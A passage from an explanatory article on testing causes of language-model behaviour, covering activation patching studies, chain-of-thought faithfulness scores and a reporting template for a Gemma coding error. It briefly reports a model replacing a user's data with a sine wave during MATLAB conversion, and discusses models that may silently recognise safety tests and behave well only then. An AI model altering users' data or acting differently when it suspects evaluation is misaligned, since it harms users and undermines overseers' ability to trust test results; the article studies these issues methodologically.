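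A cause can also be real but limited to a few prompts. In another CHIVE investigation, a model converted a user's code to MATLAB and replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Without those extra prompts, a developer might have thought that the model replaces data whenever it converts code, or that something in this one script caused the replacement.

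### Experiments on activations

Copying activations from one run into another, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, is usually called activation patching. It can test a cause that the rationale never mentions. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, used it to study how a user's opinion influences a model's judgement of a personal dispute. They gave two small models posts about disputes, with or without a remark that the poster was probably in the wrong. The remark lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5% and that of Gemma-4-E4B from 76.2% to 72.6%. In 500 responses from each model, a keyword search followed by manual checks found 113 explicit mentions of the remark by the DeepSeek model and four by Gemma.

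The researchers looked for the remark's influence in four steps:

1. They ran each response through the model twice, once with the remark in the prompt and once without. Because the response was the same, any difference in the probabilities of its next words came from the prompt.
2. They trained a small module to edit the activations in one run so that its probabilities matched those in the other.
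3. They calculated which of the module's edits mattered most. These tended to be at the question in the prompt and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation.
4. They removed the module and copied the original model's own activations at those places from one run to the other.

Copying the activations reproduced 16.2% of the change in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model. This was 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as copying the same number of activations at random positions. This test in the original model supports the hypothesis about where the influence travels, but these positions account for less than a fifth of that influence.

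A low score in an activation experiment is harder to interpret. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested how much eleven models relied on their chains of thought. They replaced the activations at the chain's tokens with activations from a run without a chain, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they replaced the activations at equally many random tokens outside the chain. If the two falls are D and D₀, the score for a layer is approximately

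score = max(0, D − D₀) / (D + D₀)

Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5. When the two falls together are very small, the score is zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model ignored its chain of thought. On multi-step general-knowledge questions, average scores ranged from 0.123 for a small Phi model down to 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. Yet in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, most of the steps Qwen3-4B wrote affected its answers. Their task forced the model to work from facts in the prompt, whereas it might already know the answer to a general-knowledge question. The score is also zero whenever the control has at least as large an effect as the chain, even if the chain matters. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that attention may have moved information from the chain to other tokens before the layer they patch.

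Finding the same internal concepts with and without a chain of thought is also weak evidence that those concepts cause the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. They used five models and four sets of questions, and kept only cases where the two answers agreed. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

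Removing shared features had a substantial effect, while removing the same number of random features that were active in only one of the two runs had almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. High overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% in relative terms, to about 54%. Some of the important shared features matched nothing in the written reasoning. The main test measures what the direct answer depends on, so it can't show that the written steps produced the answer given after a chain of thought.

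Patching one component at a time can also miss causes that work together, as in the kettle example. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much it can miss. They considered explanations in which the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the activity of k components. Such a polynomial has (k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6 coefficients. If the components influence one another linearly, patching them one at a time constrains only 1 + 3k combinations of these:

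| Components | Coefficients | Combinations constrained | Share left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

Real models aren't exactly linear, and in 185 runs of three models, single patches never left a combination completely undetermined. But in 171 of those runs, an interaction between two components was more than ten times as visible when Kadu and colleagues patched both at once. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, however, changing one component altered the effect of the next by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The risk may therefore be small in a particular case, but researchers have to patch both components to find out.

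### Behavioural causes and internal mechanisms

A developer who has verified a behavioural cause knows which change to the input alters the behaviour, and for which prompts and models. To verify a mechanism, they must also find which parts of the model produce the behaviour and how. The `randomNum` edits are good evidence that the parameter names are a behavioural cause, but they don't show how the names lead to the error. The names might make Gemma misread the function from the start, or they might affect only the sentence in which it states the range. Someone who only wants to prevent the error in this script can rename the parameters without knowing which.

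A developer can also understand part of a mechanism without being able to predict when the model will fail. The experiments on Haiku's addition, for example, revealed part of how it adds, but not which sums it will get wrong.

A proposed mechanism needs several kinds of evidence. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the case for a circuit is strong when patching it restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The removal test can be misleading because other parts of the model may compensate for the removed part, which is called the Hydra effect.

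Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on the internal workings of models and found that none had a section dedicated to the assumptions behind its causal claims. They summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good test score doesn't by itself show that a proposed mechanism is the right one. They want authors to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. The same advice applies to a prompt edit, where the main assumption is usually that nothing else relevant changed.

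### Causes that no clean edit can isolate

Some suspected causes don't correspond to any words in the prompt. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and the developer suspects that it recognised the test even though it never says so. The developer can make the scenario more realistic, but this may also make it longer and raise the apparent stakes. Telling the model that the scenario is real may increase its suspicion. Neither edit isolates the effect of recognising the test.

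The developer could combine several imperfect edits with different side effects, such as adding realistic detail in one version, removing an implausible coincidence in another, and shortening the prompt in a third. If the behaviour changes in all three, recognition of the test becomes a more likely cause, because the side effects are less likely to explain every result. A control version could add as many words as the first without making the scenario more realistic. Together, these results would still be weaker evidence than one clean edit, since all three edited versions might share an unnoticed side effect.

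Another option is to change a representation inside the model, such as by suppressing activity associated with being tested. This needs a control that suppresses unrelated activity to the same degree, and evidence that the representation matches its label. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is hard to judge how far to trust such tools without a known answer to compare against. They propose testing the tools first on behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt. The three tools they tried didn't help with those behaviours, which is a reason for caution in harder cases where the answer isn't known.

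If the suspected cause is in the training data, a clean test may require retraining the model without the suspected examples. A developer who can't do this should report the cause as a hypothesis, however well it explains the fault.

### A reporting template

A short report should let another developer repeat the experiment and see which explanations it leaves open. For the `randomNum` error, it could look like this:

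| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Gemma-3-27B says that the output of `randomNum(max, min)` stops at or near `max` |
| Measure | One yes/no question, fixed before the edits and answered by another model |
| Original rate | 26 of 30 responses (87%) |
| Hypothesis | Parameter names that suggest a range cause the error |
| Source of the hypothesis | An investigator model that read Gemma's responses |
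| Main edit | Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, leaving the arithmetic unchanged |
| Result | 1 of 30 (3%), a fall of 83 points; 95% confidence interval about 62 to 92 points |
| Control edit | Rename them to `upper` and `lower`: 57% |
| Other names | `a` and `min`: 17%; `max` and `offset`: 7%; `multiplier` and `offset`: 10%; `range` and `offset`: 20% |
| Rival: the surrounding code causes the error | Not supported: 93% with the function alone |
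| Rival: Gemma avoids pointing out a bug | Possibly a partial cause: 43% when asked to find bugs |
| Rival: Gemma lacks an explanation of the parameters | Unresolved: 73% with a comment, but the comment repeats both names |
| Rerun | Published with the same counts as the first test, so possibly not a new batch; repeat with 30 new samples of each prompt |
| Scope | One model and one script, without a chain of thought |
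| Mechanism | Unknown |
| Repair on fresh cases | Not tested; try neutral names in other functions whose parameter names suggest the wrong range, and compare with a repair based on a rival explanation |
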